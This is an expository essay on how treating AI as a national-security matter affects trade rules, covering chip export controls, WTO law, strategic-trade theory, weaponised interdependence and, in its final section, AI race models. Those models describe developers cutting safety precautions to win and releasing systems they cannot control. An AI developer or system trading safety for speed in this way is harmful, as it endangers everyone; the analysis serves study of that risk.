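# Securitisation of AI development and its consequences for international economic institutions

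## What securitisation of AI means and which economic rules it could change

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security matter that justifies measures outside normal politics. (In finance, the word means bundling loans into tradable securities.) Artificial intelligence (AI) lends itself to this treatment because armies, spy agencies and ordinary businesses all have uses for it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds.

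Such policies could affect the liberal economic order, the system of open, rule-based and non-discriminatory trade and finance that states built after 1945. Its institutions include the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested that governments that saw enough military or economic value in AI might take the lead in developing it, spend heavily on a race, and undermine that order in the process.

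### How an issue becomes a security matter

The concept of securitisation comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and mainly from the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars traditionally understood security as a state's ability to defend itself by military means. In the 1990s, some wanted to add poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School worried that calling these security issues would bring emergency powers into each new field, so its members studied what happens when someone describes an issue as a matter of security. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, traces this approach to the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that changes something in the world, such as naming a ship.

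American policy on AI chips illustrates all five parts of the definition. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce placed new export controls (bans or licence requirements on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad) on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It expanded the controls on AI chips in October 2023. In April 2025 it restricted even the chips that the American firms Nvidia and AMD sold specifically for the Chinese market, then lifted that ban in July. These dates come from a timeline of US measures in *Fragmentation, Securitisation and Interdependencies in the Global Economy*, by Oreglia, Jia and colleagues.

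The securitising actor is whoever declares that something is under threat, usually a person or body with authority. For the chip controls, this is the US government. The threat it describes is that China's armed forces will use American chips to build better weapons and intelligence systems. The referent object is what the actor says needs protection, here the national security of the United States. The audience is the group that has to accept the argument before it can justify extraordinary measures. It includes Congress, voters and the allied governments whose companies sell similar equipment. The extraordinary measures are the controls themselves, which stop sales that both buyer and seller want. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a "securitising move".

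The referent object can also be an industry, a whole economy or humanity. When it is larger than a state, scholars use the term macrosecuritisation. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity is an example, and it tends to call for cooperation with China, whereas the chip controls try to deny China a technology. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) observes that macrosecuritisation and securitisation by individual states can coexist, but that rivalry between states often hinders the joint action a global danger would need. It also distinguishes language about threats, which points to an adversary, from language about risks, which calls for precautions.

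As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain, a successful securitisation shows that people were persuaded of a threat, but not whether the state's survival was ever at stake. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet only terrorism has brought emergency powers. Studying speeches cannot show whether Chinese forces gain much from American chips, which requires evidence about the chips and weapons themselves. The theory itself leans against emergency treatment, because its founders generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. Some critics reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment.

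Scholars disagree about how extraordinary a measure has to be to count as securitisation. Floyd (2019), in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, points out that researchers have almost ignored economic cases, partly because so few meet the original standard, under which a government must break free of normal rules. Other scholars use looser tests. Mark Salter looks for new executive powers, and Sarah Léonard looks for a policy that is new to the issue in its setting. Floyd asks only that an actor change its behaviour and justify the change by referring to the warning. The chip controls pass Floyd's test easily and probably Léonard's. They meet Salter's less well, because the Department of Commerce acted under licensing powers it already held. The choice of test therefore largely determines how much securitisation of AI a researcher will find.

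Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were unsure about economic security. They doubted that a company could claim a right to survive unless its collapse would bring down the wider economy, because firms fail all the time in a market economy. They counted an economic threat to a state as existential only if it endangered the state's access to outside supply. By that strict test, China, which lost a source of chips, has a better case for saying it faces an existential economic threat than the United States, which cut off the supply. Floyd objects that a theory in which actors and audiences decide what counts as a threat should not impose such a limit.

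The 1998 book also connects securitisation to trade rules. In Floyd's summary of its economic chapter, the measures a state might take in the name of security include protectionism and breaking the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. The summary also includes the liberal economic order as a referent object that national protectionism can threaten. Officials who warn that trade barriers will destroy the system may therefore also be making a securitising move.

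### Why the AI supply chain crosses borders

An American licence rule can hurt a Chinese company because no country makes everything that AI needs. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD lead in chip design. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and combines the chips with memory from South Korea. Operators then install thousands of chips in data centres, which supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Developers either sell access to their models over the internet or publish the models for others to download.

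Firms specialised in this way because factories and machines cost so much that a supplier needs customers worldwide to pay for them. This specialisation created chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain that only a few suppliers control and where others could not quickly replace them.

Counting a product's suppliers can be misleading. When Huawei, the Chinese technology company, launched its P30 Pro smartphone in 2019, Japanese companies supplied 896 of the components, Korean companies 562, Chinese companies 80 and American companies 15. Yet Oreglia and colleagues found American intellectual property, software or tools at every step. In May 2019 the United States required American firms to get a licence before selling to Huawei, but Huawei could still buy the same technology through third parties. A year later Washington closed that gap by reviving a rule from 1959 to block sales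 to Huawei of any product containing American technology, wherever the maker was based. Huawei's business suffered badly and then recovered, partly because phones are modular and the company could replace many of the parts. AI chips may be harder to replace, so the phone case is better evidence of how far American rules reach than of how well a target can adapt.

### The rules and bodies of the economic order

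Twenty-three governments negotiated the GATT in 1947, and it came into force the next year. The WTO began administering it in 1995 and added agreements on services and intellectual property. All three agreements are relevant to AI because chips are goods, cloud computing is a service, and chip designs are intellectual property.

The system is based on most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. A member that gives one country a trade advantage must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to every other member. If India cuts its tariff on servers from Japan, it must also cut its tariff on servers from Brazil. The rule applies to exports as well as imports, since Article I in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986) also covers products "destined for" other countries and the formalities of exporting. A licensing system that lets chips go freely to Japan but withholds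 them from China is hard to reconcile with this rule.

Article XI of *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade* applies even more directly to the chip controls. It allows members to restrict imports or exports only through duties and similar charges, and explicitly forbids using quotas or export licences to do so. The reasoning is that a tariff puts a visible price on trade, while a quota or a refused licence stops it. The article has its own exceptions, including one for temporary measures against critical shortages of food or other essential products. Despite the ban, Noémie Laurens, a contributor to the collection by Oreglia and colleagues, finds that WTO rules give exporters of critical minerals ample room to restrict sales.

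For AI the larger gap is Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a member depart from trade rules to protect its essential security interests. Governments rarely used such clauses until recently, but now use them more often and over a wider range of issues. They also dispute how far WTO judges may review a decision to use one.

The GATT's national treatment rule prohibits members from favouring domestic goods over imports once the imports are inside the country, but it allows governments to subsidise domestic producers and to favour them when buying for their own use. Although a separate WTO agreement limits subsidies, a government that funds a national AI programme starts from a stronger legal position than one that bans chip exports without a security argument for doing so.

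In WTO dispute settlement, one government complains about another's measure and a panel rules on whether the measure breaks WTO agreements. The WTO can authorise retaliation against a government that loses and does not comply, but it has no other way to enforce a ruling. Only governments can bring complaints, so a company that loses a market has to persuade its own government to act.

The IMF monitors exchange rates and lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. The World Bank lends to poorer countries for development.

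### Dafoe's agenda and the four claims

The idea that securitising AI could damage the liberal economic order originated in *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe argued that "even the mere perception" of AI's military or economic potential could shift leadership in AI to governments. A massively funded race could follow, and perhaps the securitisation of AI development, which in turn could undermine that order. He hedged throughout, gave the sequence only a few sentences, and for the last step referred readers to a 2017 paper by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. The agenda should not count as evidence for the hypothesis, because its purpose was to pose questions and Dafoe warned that it ranged beyond his own expertise.

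His discussion of economics starts with AI firms' tendency to grow very large, because more customers bring more data and better products. Countries without such firms fear missing the most profitable part of the industry. He thought this could lead to AI mercantilism, in which states try to keep AI capability and its profits at home at other countries' expense. He had national champions in mind, and he cited China's exclusion of Google and Facebook and the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google as examples of governments seeking a larger share.

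Dafoe noted that in 2018 researchers still published most basic AI work openly. He thought this might change if governments came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as strategic, and he asked which legal tools they would use to control companies and close off research. In his view, if a race is likely anyway, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He defined a race by the large gain from being ahead of others, which gives each competitor a reason to give up safety or openness for speed.

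He also wrote that economic analysis matters most while AI has no strategic military benefit. Once it has one, he expected security logic to override economic concerns, or at least shape them strongly.

Dafoe's sequence breaks down into four claims that evidence can test:

1. Governments and publics come to see AI as strategic.
2. States take the lead in developing it from companies.
3. States pay for a race against one another.
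4. Trade rules and institutions weaken as a result.

Dafoe used "securitised" loosely, to mean treating AI research as a matter of national security, and he grouped it with the race. In the Copenhagen sense, securitisation begins earlier, with how people describe AI, so here it belongs to the first claim.

Governments may securitise AI for military or economic reasons, and these put pressure on different rules. A government worried about Chinese weapons will turn to export controls and can cite the security exception. One worried about falling behind in a profitable industry is more likely to use subsidies, government purchasing and tariffs, for which a security argument may look weak. Many governments have both worries and do not separate them in public, so the motive behind a given measure is hard to establish.

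The last claim also does not depend on the middle two. The United States restricted chip exports while private companies went on designing the chips and building the models. *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) describes how framing alone could have this effect. Large international firms usually lobby well against limits on their business, but open opposition becomes difficult when politicians present a limit as essential to national security and firms cannot tell what it will cost them. Bauerle Danzman studies a 2018 American law that tightened the screening of foreign investment. Companies either stayed out of the debate or worked quietly through trade associations. It is unclear whether AI firms behave the same way, since some of them ask for controls on China themselves.

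The words "as a result" in the fourth claim are the hardest to support, because the trading system is under strain for other reasons. *Tariffs cause unprecedented disruption to global trade rules, WTO chief says* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) cites WTO data showing that 72 per cent of world trade was on MFN terms, down from about 80 per cent before President Donald Trump raised tariffs on most of America's trading partners that year. AI policy did not cause that fall. In February 2026 the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, asked members to discuss the MFN principle (Business Recorder, *WTO chief urges members to discuss core MFN rule*, 2026). The following month she said that the multilateral system had fundamentally changed (Le Poidevin, *WTO chief*, 2026). One of her deputies is more optimistic, stressing that none of the 166 members has ever left and that more than 20 governments are negotiating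 to join (WTO Center, *DDG Nordquist*).

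## Theories of why states intervene in strategic technologies and restrict trade

Securitisation theory explains how a government wins acceptance for restricting trade, but not why it would pick chips rather than wheat or what it could hope to gain. Scholars turn to economics and to theories of power between states to answer those questions.

### What makes an asset strategic

Politicians often call a technology strategic simply because it is important. Three years after his research agenda, Dafoe took up the question with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, argue that importance is not enough, because markets and armies already supply many important things well. They reserve the word for assets that need attention from the highest levels of the state, and they offer a formula:

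Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people making a decision. It leads firms or individual branches of the armed forces to invest too little or take too much risk if the state does not intervene. Nationalisation is the extent to which the cost or benefit falls on one country rather than also on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here. The three factors are multiplied together, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic.

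Ding and Dafoe see no strategic reason for the state to intervene in wheat, published basic science or machine guns, though all three are important. So many countries grow wheat that a buyer who loses one supplier can find another. Basic science has a large externality, since the people who pay for it capture little of the benefit, but once it is published, rivals can read it too. Every army needs machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them.

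One theory of state intervention distinguishes three kinds of externality. The cumulative kind arises where early leaders are hard to catch because of high fixed costs, economies of scale or knowledge that comes only with experience. Chinese makers of aircraft engines, for example, still lag the leading producers despite state support. The infrastructure kind arises where a technology helps many users who do not pay its developer, as railways helped American manufacturers and food wholesalers between 1850 and 1890. The dependency kind arises where few suppliers make something essential and an adversary could cut it off. A company choosing a supplier weighs its own risk but not the harm a cutoff would do to the country. During the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British naval blockade stopped shipments to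 Germany.

Ding and Dafoe use American fears of Japan in the 1980s to show what happens when officials misjudge which goods are strategic. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and got Japan and other countries to limit their exports for five years. But many countries made standard machine tools, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile the armed forces overlooked a real dependency. In November 1988 Avtex, a struggling textile company, announced that it would close, and officials discovered that nobody else made the rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets.

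Ding and Dafoe concede that such cases cannot prove that identifying strategic assets correctly makes states richer or stronger, because too many other factors affect the outcome. They also judged these decisions with decades of hindsight that officials in 1986 did not have.

### Chips, model weights and training data

Chips have all three kinds of externality. Only a few firms can afford the research and factories, better chips raise productivity across the electronics industry, and a small group of plants supplies the chips for military aircraft and radar. Ding and Dafoe were writing about integrated circuits in general, but their argument is stronger for advanced AI chips, which fewer firms can make.

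The externalities that make a technology strategic can call for conflicting policies. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms held about half of the world market for chip-making equipment, so Washington could deny China equipment it depended on. But those firms stay ahead by selling as much as they can worldwide. If they lose their Chinese customers, European and Japanese competitors can take the sales and close the gap. An export control therefore exploits China's dependency but risks America's cumulative lead.

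Model weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the finished model responds. Ding and Dafoe do not discuss them, but their test produces different results for secret and published weights. Secret weights carry a cumulative advantage because the cost of training keeps most competitors out. But a thief can copy them, and a theft by a foreign government could harm the country far more than the company. The company has reason to spend on security only up to the value of its own losses, so the state has a reason to set security standards. Published weights score low on nationalisation, much as published science does, because anyone in any country can use them.

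Whether training data brings a cumulative advantage also depends on its source. The data that users supply to platforms such as Facebook and Amazon does, for the reason that Dafoe, in his agenda, gave for the growth of AI firms, but any developer can collect text on the open web, so it brings no such advantage.

Branches of a military may fail to share useful data with each other, as Ding and Dafoe find happened with radar in Germany. The German navy began developing radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. If a navy today withholds sensor data that an army could use to train its own models, the remedy is to order the navy to share it, since restricting trade would not help.

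For AI as a whole, Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure externality matters most. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades and many further inventions to spread through industry. Policymakers have instead concentrated on dependency, particularly on denying hardware to China. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a government that wants national strength should pay more attention to how widely its own firms and ministries use AI. Ding and Dafoe also doubt that a country could stay ahead for long in military uses that draw on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance.

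An externality does not by itself justify an industrial policy. Ding and Dafoe warn that cost overruns, lobbying for favours and poor choices of firms to support could do more damage than the market failure.

### Strategic-trade theory

Spencer and Brander explain in *Strategic trade policy* (2008) that economists use "strategic" to describe firms whose profits depend on one another's decisions, rather than military aims or the importance of an industry. They helped found the theory of strategic trade policy in the early 1980s. Until then, most trade theorists assumed markets so competitive that no firm earned more than a normal return, which meant that an export subsidy only gave foreign customers a discount. Where only a few firms compete, profits may be large, and a government may be able to capture them for its own firm.

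Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, gives an example with two aircraft makers, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe. The market has room for only one of them. If both produce, each loses 5. If one produces alone, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Boeing has a head start and commits to producing first, so Airbus stays out to avoid a loss.

Now suppose Europe promises, before Boeing commits itself, to pay Airbus 10 if it produces. Airbus will earn 5 if Boeing also produces (10 minus 5) and 110 if Boeing does not (100 plus 10). Both are better than nothing, so Airbus will produce whether or not Boeing does. Boeing anticipates this and stays out. European taxpayers pay 10 and Airbus earns 110, so Europe gains 100 and America loses the same amount.

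Krugman's example ends there, but America could make the same promise to Boeing. Both firms would then enter. Each would lose 5 in the market, receive 10 from its government and report a profit of 5. Each country would have paid 10 for its firm to earn 5, leaving the country 5 worse off than if its firm had stayed out.

| Who subsidises | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit | America's net gain | Europe's net gain |
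|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Boeing commits first) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Europe only | 0 | 110 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

A government that judged the policy by its champion's accounts would think it had worked even in the last row.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The market must offer an unusually large profit, and the government must know roughly how large it is. Each side has one firm, and no third firm can enter and compete the profit away. Both firms sell all their aircraft to customers elsewhere, so neither government has to weigh the benefit of lower prices to its own airlines. Boeing must also believe that Europe will keep paying the subsidy, or the subsidy will not deter Boeing from entering.

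Krugman's version also leaves out retaliation. With his numbers, America would do better to stay out once Europe had firmly committed itself, since matching the subsidy would cost it 5 and staying out would cost nothing. But each government may try to commit itself first, and both may end up paying subsidies.

Spencer and Brander give another example, in which a country does gain by retaliating. Both firms are profitable without subsidies, and each country earns 25. If one country subsidises its exports, it earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. Each government gains by subsidising whatever the other does (35 rather than 25, or 10 rather than 5), yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives governments a reason to sign trade agreements that limit subsidies.

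AI only partly fits these examples. Developing a leading model has high fixed costs, as developing an airliner does, but more than two companies do it. Nobody knows how much profit will remain after they compete. Governments also have to consider the many domestic businesses that would benefit from cheap foreign AI.

Krugman adds a separate argument for intervention, based on knowledge that spreads from the firm that created it to others. A subsidy may harm foreign competitors if the knowledge stays within the country, but may help them if it crosses borders. Ding and Dafoe later called this distinction nationalisation. Krugman thought free trade was no longer the best policy in every case, but was still a "reasonable rule of thumb".

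### Weaponised interdependence

A government may also intervene to gain power over an adversary, whether or not its own firms profit. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) describes how a state can use a hub in an economic network to spy on others or cut them off. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in the network brings.

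Farrell and Newman argue that global networks concentrate power, whereas earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected them to spread it more evenly over time. A newcomer usually joins the network that most others already use, which makes that network more useful to the next newcomer. Leaving makes sense only if many members leave together. Companies build hubs in this way to save money, and governments later discover that they can use these hubs.

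Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. In the 1970s a New York bank, later called Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors feared depending on that system, so a group of them built SWIFT. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, and became the kind of hub its founders had wanted to avoid.

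Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can watch everyone, is the ability to gather information that passes through the hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to deny others the use of it. Both require physical or legal control over a hub that others cannot easily bypass. If several states share control, they have to cooperate. The state also needs laws and agencies to compel the companies involved. Privacy law may prevent it from collecting data, and a government that can collect data may still lack the power to order a cutoff.

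In finance, the United States could both read SWIFT's data and exclude countries from the system if its European allies agreed. On the internet, it could obtain data from American companies without asking its allies, but it could not use the internet as a chokepoint because it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut off a whole country.

Farrell and Newman did not expect states to gain this kind of leverage in ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. They had only anecdotal evidence for manufacturing supply chains, including early reports about Huawei, so their theory needs some adjustment to fit AI chips. A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, but a chip keeps working after its seller leaves the market, and a buyer who expects a ban can stockpile. Cutting off chips should therefore take effect more slowly than cutting off payments. Cloud computing is closer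 to SWIFT, because a provider can switch off a customer's access at once. The United States also shares control of the chip supply chain with Taiwan and the Netherlands, among others, so it needs their cooperation or a legal claim over the American technology in their products.

The 2019 article already listed China among the few powers that increasingly had their own hubs. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* cover story, Farrell and Newman argue that the age of weaponised interdependence truly began in June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China. In their view, the United States is now discovering what it is like when others use its own methods against it.

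### The geoeconomic order

Roberts, Choer Moraes and Ferguson (2019) argue in *Toward a Geoeconomic World Order* that an order is emerging in which security shapes everyday decisions about trade and investment. This change goes much further than using these methods only against a few countries such as Iran, which could leave most trade as it was. In the order that flourished after the Cold War, they write, security had two roles in trade law. It justified the system, since people expected trade to make war less likely, and it was the basis for an exception that states seldom used.

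The theories differ mainly over how governments count gains. Suppose a trade agreement would raise American income by 2 per cent and Chinese income by 4 per cent. A US government that cares about absolute gains signs it, because Americans will be richer. One that cares about relative gains may refuse, because China will have closed part of the gap and can spend the extra income on its armed forces.

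Roberts and colleagues explain the timing by the rise of China. The Soviet Union was a military rival of the United States but a weak economic one. Japan was a strong economic rival in the 1980s but depended on American protection. China is both a military and an economic rival, and the gap between the American and Chinese economies narrowed sharply around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. They also point to rising inequality in the United States, which turned voters against trade, and to differences between the two countries' political and economic systems.

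Some scholars observe that weaponised interdependence has a "use-it-and-lose-it" quality. When a state exploits its control of a network hub, others have more reason to build an alternative, as some did with payment systems outside SWIFT.

The limits on machine tools complicate this account. Ding and Dafoe found that national security concerns were the main reason for the limits, even though Japan was an ally. Such concerns can therefore lead a state to restrict trade with a country that is not a military rival.

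Roberts and colleagues present the two orders as simplified types and do not claim that one has replaced the other, which makes their thesis hard to refute. Thorstensen (2026) argues more boldly in *Geoeconomics and International Trade* that the change is a structural shift in how governments run trade, rather than a temporary departure from the rules. She also accepts that most trade still takes place under multilaterally agreed tariffs. These positions are compatible, because governments can change their reasons for trading long before they change most of their tariffs.

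### AI nationalism and the case for open rules

In 1937 the economist Joan Robinson used the phrase "beggar thy neighbour" for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. She was describing governments that tried to protect jobs during the Great Depression through tariffs and exchange rates. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) argues that governments may be doing something similar with AI when they restrict flows of data, exclude foreign firms from incentives for high-speed computing, or limit exports of chips. She calls the United States an extreme example because it has restricted China's access to chips, personal data and capital.

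Some of these policies may distort trade unintentionally. European data protection law lets personal data flow freely only to places that the European Union considers safe, and the EU had approved just fifteen by 2024. The law is meant to protect privacy, but it may still make European data harder for developers elsewhere to get. Aaronson fears that such policies will erode trust between nations and leave poorer countries less able to build AI for their own needs. She also says that her cases are selective and that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. The countries that have adopted them tend to be rich and already strong in AI.

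In its modern meaning, "beggar-thy-neighbour" covers any benefit to one country at another's expense. Krugman's aircraft subsidy fits this exactly, since it moves a profit of 100 from America to Europe. Chip controls fit Robinson's original meaning less well. The governments she described wanted to sell more abroad and buy less, whereas chip controls make American firms sell less. Washington accepts this loss to impose a larger one on China.

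Armstrong and Quah (2025), in *Weaponizing the International Economic System*, distinguish security competition from economic competition. In security competition, a state tries to get ahead by holding its rivals down, and its position relative to them matters more than whether it becomes richer or poorer. In economic competition, a state tries to become more productive, for example by improving schools and research, and other countries can gain as well.

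They call a trade barrier protectionist only if it serves special interests and has no other justification. They use the term "pragmatic pluralism" for a government's choice to accept some inefficiency for the sake of resilience, national security or jobs that hold a society together. They think economists should resist protectionism but help governments pursue these other goals more effectively. In practice, the two are hard to separate. A ban on foreign AI chips could both protect a country against sabotage and enrich a domestic chip maker, and the government would cite security whatever its motive.

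Armstrong and Quah also worry that the pursuit of security has no natural limit. Governments treat security as worth any sacrifice, and most modern technology has both civilian and military uses, so the list of restricted goods tends to grow. They warn of an "epic fail", in which each country restricts trade for its own safety and all become poorer and less secure.

Armstrong and Quah's main reply to the theories of coercion is that open rules are a source of security. Under most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, a country that loses one buyer or supplier can turn to others on equal terms. In 2020 China blocked several Australian exports for political reasons. Within about a year Australian firms had redirected a significant share of them to other markets, and export values had substantially recovered. In 2010 China, which then produced 95 per cent of the world's rare-earth metals, restricted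 exports of them to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices rose, new suppliers entered, and within two years China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply fell from over 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. Armstrong and Quah conclude that a state can keep market power in an open economy only as long as it does not abuse it.

These cases are weaker evidence about AI chips. Australia could redirect its coal because many countries buy it, and Farrell and Newman said their theory did not apply to this kind of market. Rare earths are a closer parallel, but after two years Japan still bought about half its supply from China. The episodes also cannot show how much the trade rules helped, since a coal exporter with other potential customers would probably have found some buyers without the WTO.

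### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ first on which countries a government will target. In strategic-trade theory, an ally's company is as much a competitor as an enemy's, and the standard example is competition between America and Europe. Roberts and colleagues would expect the heaviest restrictions to fall on a country that is both an economic and a military rival. Restrictions aimed only at China would support their account, while subsidies and tariffs aimed equally at Europe and Japan would look more like competition for profits.

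The theories also differ on what a government wants its own companies to do. A government that hopes to capture profits should encourage its chip makers to sell everywhere, including to China, while one that wants to keep a rival from gaining military or technological power will stop sales to that rival and accept the lost profits. A government that subsidises chip factories and bans some of their exports is pursuing both aims, and the bans make it more expensive to capture profits.

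The disagreement about hubs is mostly about time. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, while Armstrong and Quah, like Roberts and colleagues, expect customers to look for alternatives once a state abuses its position. Both could be right, since a control might work for five years and then leave the country that imposed it with less influence than before. How long a control works depends on how fast engineers can copy machines such as ASML's, and no theory predicts the number of years.

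Concern for relative gains does not necessarily rule out trade agreements. In Spencer and Brander's example, an agreement to stop subsidies raises each country's payoff from 10 to 25 and leaves neither ahead, so even a government that cares only about its rank has no reason to refuse. It would refuse an agreement that gave it 20 and its rival 30. Bargaining over AI may be difficult because nobody knows in advance who will gain more.

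Economists also cannot tell from theory whether a particular subsidy is worthwhile, because they choose the numbers in their examples to make a point. If a third company entered the aircraft market and competed away the profit of 100, Europe would have paid the subsidy of 10 for nothing. To study the real contest between Boeing and Airbus, economists needed figures on costs and demand. Gernot Klepper, of the Kiel Institute of World Economics, notes that Richard Baldwin and Krugman built a simulation of the market that the Airbus A300 entered. Even the size of the subsidy was not obvious, because Germany had also guaranteed its Airbus partner a favourable exchange rate, which cost about 240 million Deutschmarks in 1990.

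## Race models and the dispute over a state-led AI programme

In models of AI races, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a developer in a hurry might release a system it cannot control, which would endanger both sides. This shared danger is absent when two governments subsidise rival aircraft makers, where the worst outcome is that both waste money. The models leave out trade, so they provide no evidence that securitising AI weakens the WTO. They are useful for judging whether states should lead AI development and fund a race, because the two sides of that dispute make different guesses about quantities in the models, such as the size of the lead and the danger of the technology.

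### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that many later researchers start from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that hits every team.

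A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the other winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. Call the leader's safety s. The follower has two options:

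- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e) × s.
- It can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. Since it starts d behind, it needs a safety just below s − d, and this is also the payoff it can expect.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − d > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. When d/e is less than 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − d/e.

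With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could win by setting its safety just under 0.2, but it would gain no more than the 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) it gets by accepting defeat. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, the follower could have overtaken it and earned almost 0.3, against 0.25 for accepting defeat. If enmity rises to 1, the leader still wins, but it cuts its safety to 0.2 because the follower is more desperate, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

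The chance of disaster for some other values is as follows:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

### Securitisation as a rise in enmity

An official who describes a rival's progress in AI as a threat to national survival seems to raise enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered lagging behind a rival unacceptable. On this reading, securitisation could raise the figure in the example from 60 to 80 per cent with no change in the technology.

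However, only the follower's enmity enters the calculation, because the leader is guarding against being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their results do not show that only the follower's matters. If the United States is ahead, an American speech about the Chinese threat makes the race more dangerous only if it leads Chinese officials to mind an American victory more. Export controls could plausibly have that effect, but showing this would require evidence from Beijing.

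Enmity is also the ratio of the loss from a rival's success to the loss from a disaster. If a government puts these losses at 50 and 100, its enmity is 0.5. If it comes to believe that the loss from a disaster would be 200, its enmity falls to 0.25, although it dislikes its rival as much as before. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster then drops from 60 to 20 per cent. Securitisation could therefore make a race safer when it treats AI as a threat to humanity, but it makes the race more dangerous when the threat is a rival's success and the aim is to protect one nation.

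Governments that securitise AI may change the other quantities too. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 60 per cent. A government might also merge its companies into a single project, leaving fewer teams, or impose secrecy, so that teams know less about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that both changes usually reduce the danger. Even in this simple model, securitisation could therefore raise or lower the danger overall.

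### What later models change

The most surprising finding of the 2013 model is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas for two teams give no chance of disaster when neither knows even its own capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know all capabilities. With five teams that know all capabilities, the chance is 67 per cent.

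Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than privacy only if luck plays a small part in the race. In the 2013 model, the state with the higher score always wins. They add a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how much a small advantage improves a state's odds. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal and a state gains little by cutting safety, so it rarely does.

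They illustrate this with the American missile programme. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better information might have slowed the American programme. But building more missiles differs from building less safe ones, and the researchers picked their cases to illustrate the model rather than test it.

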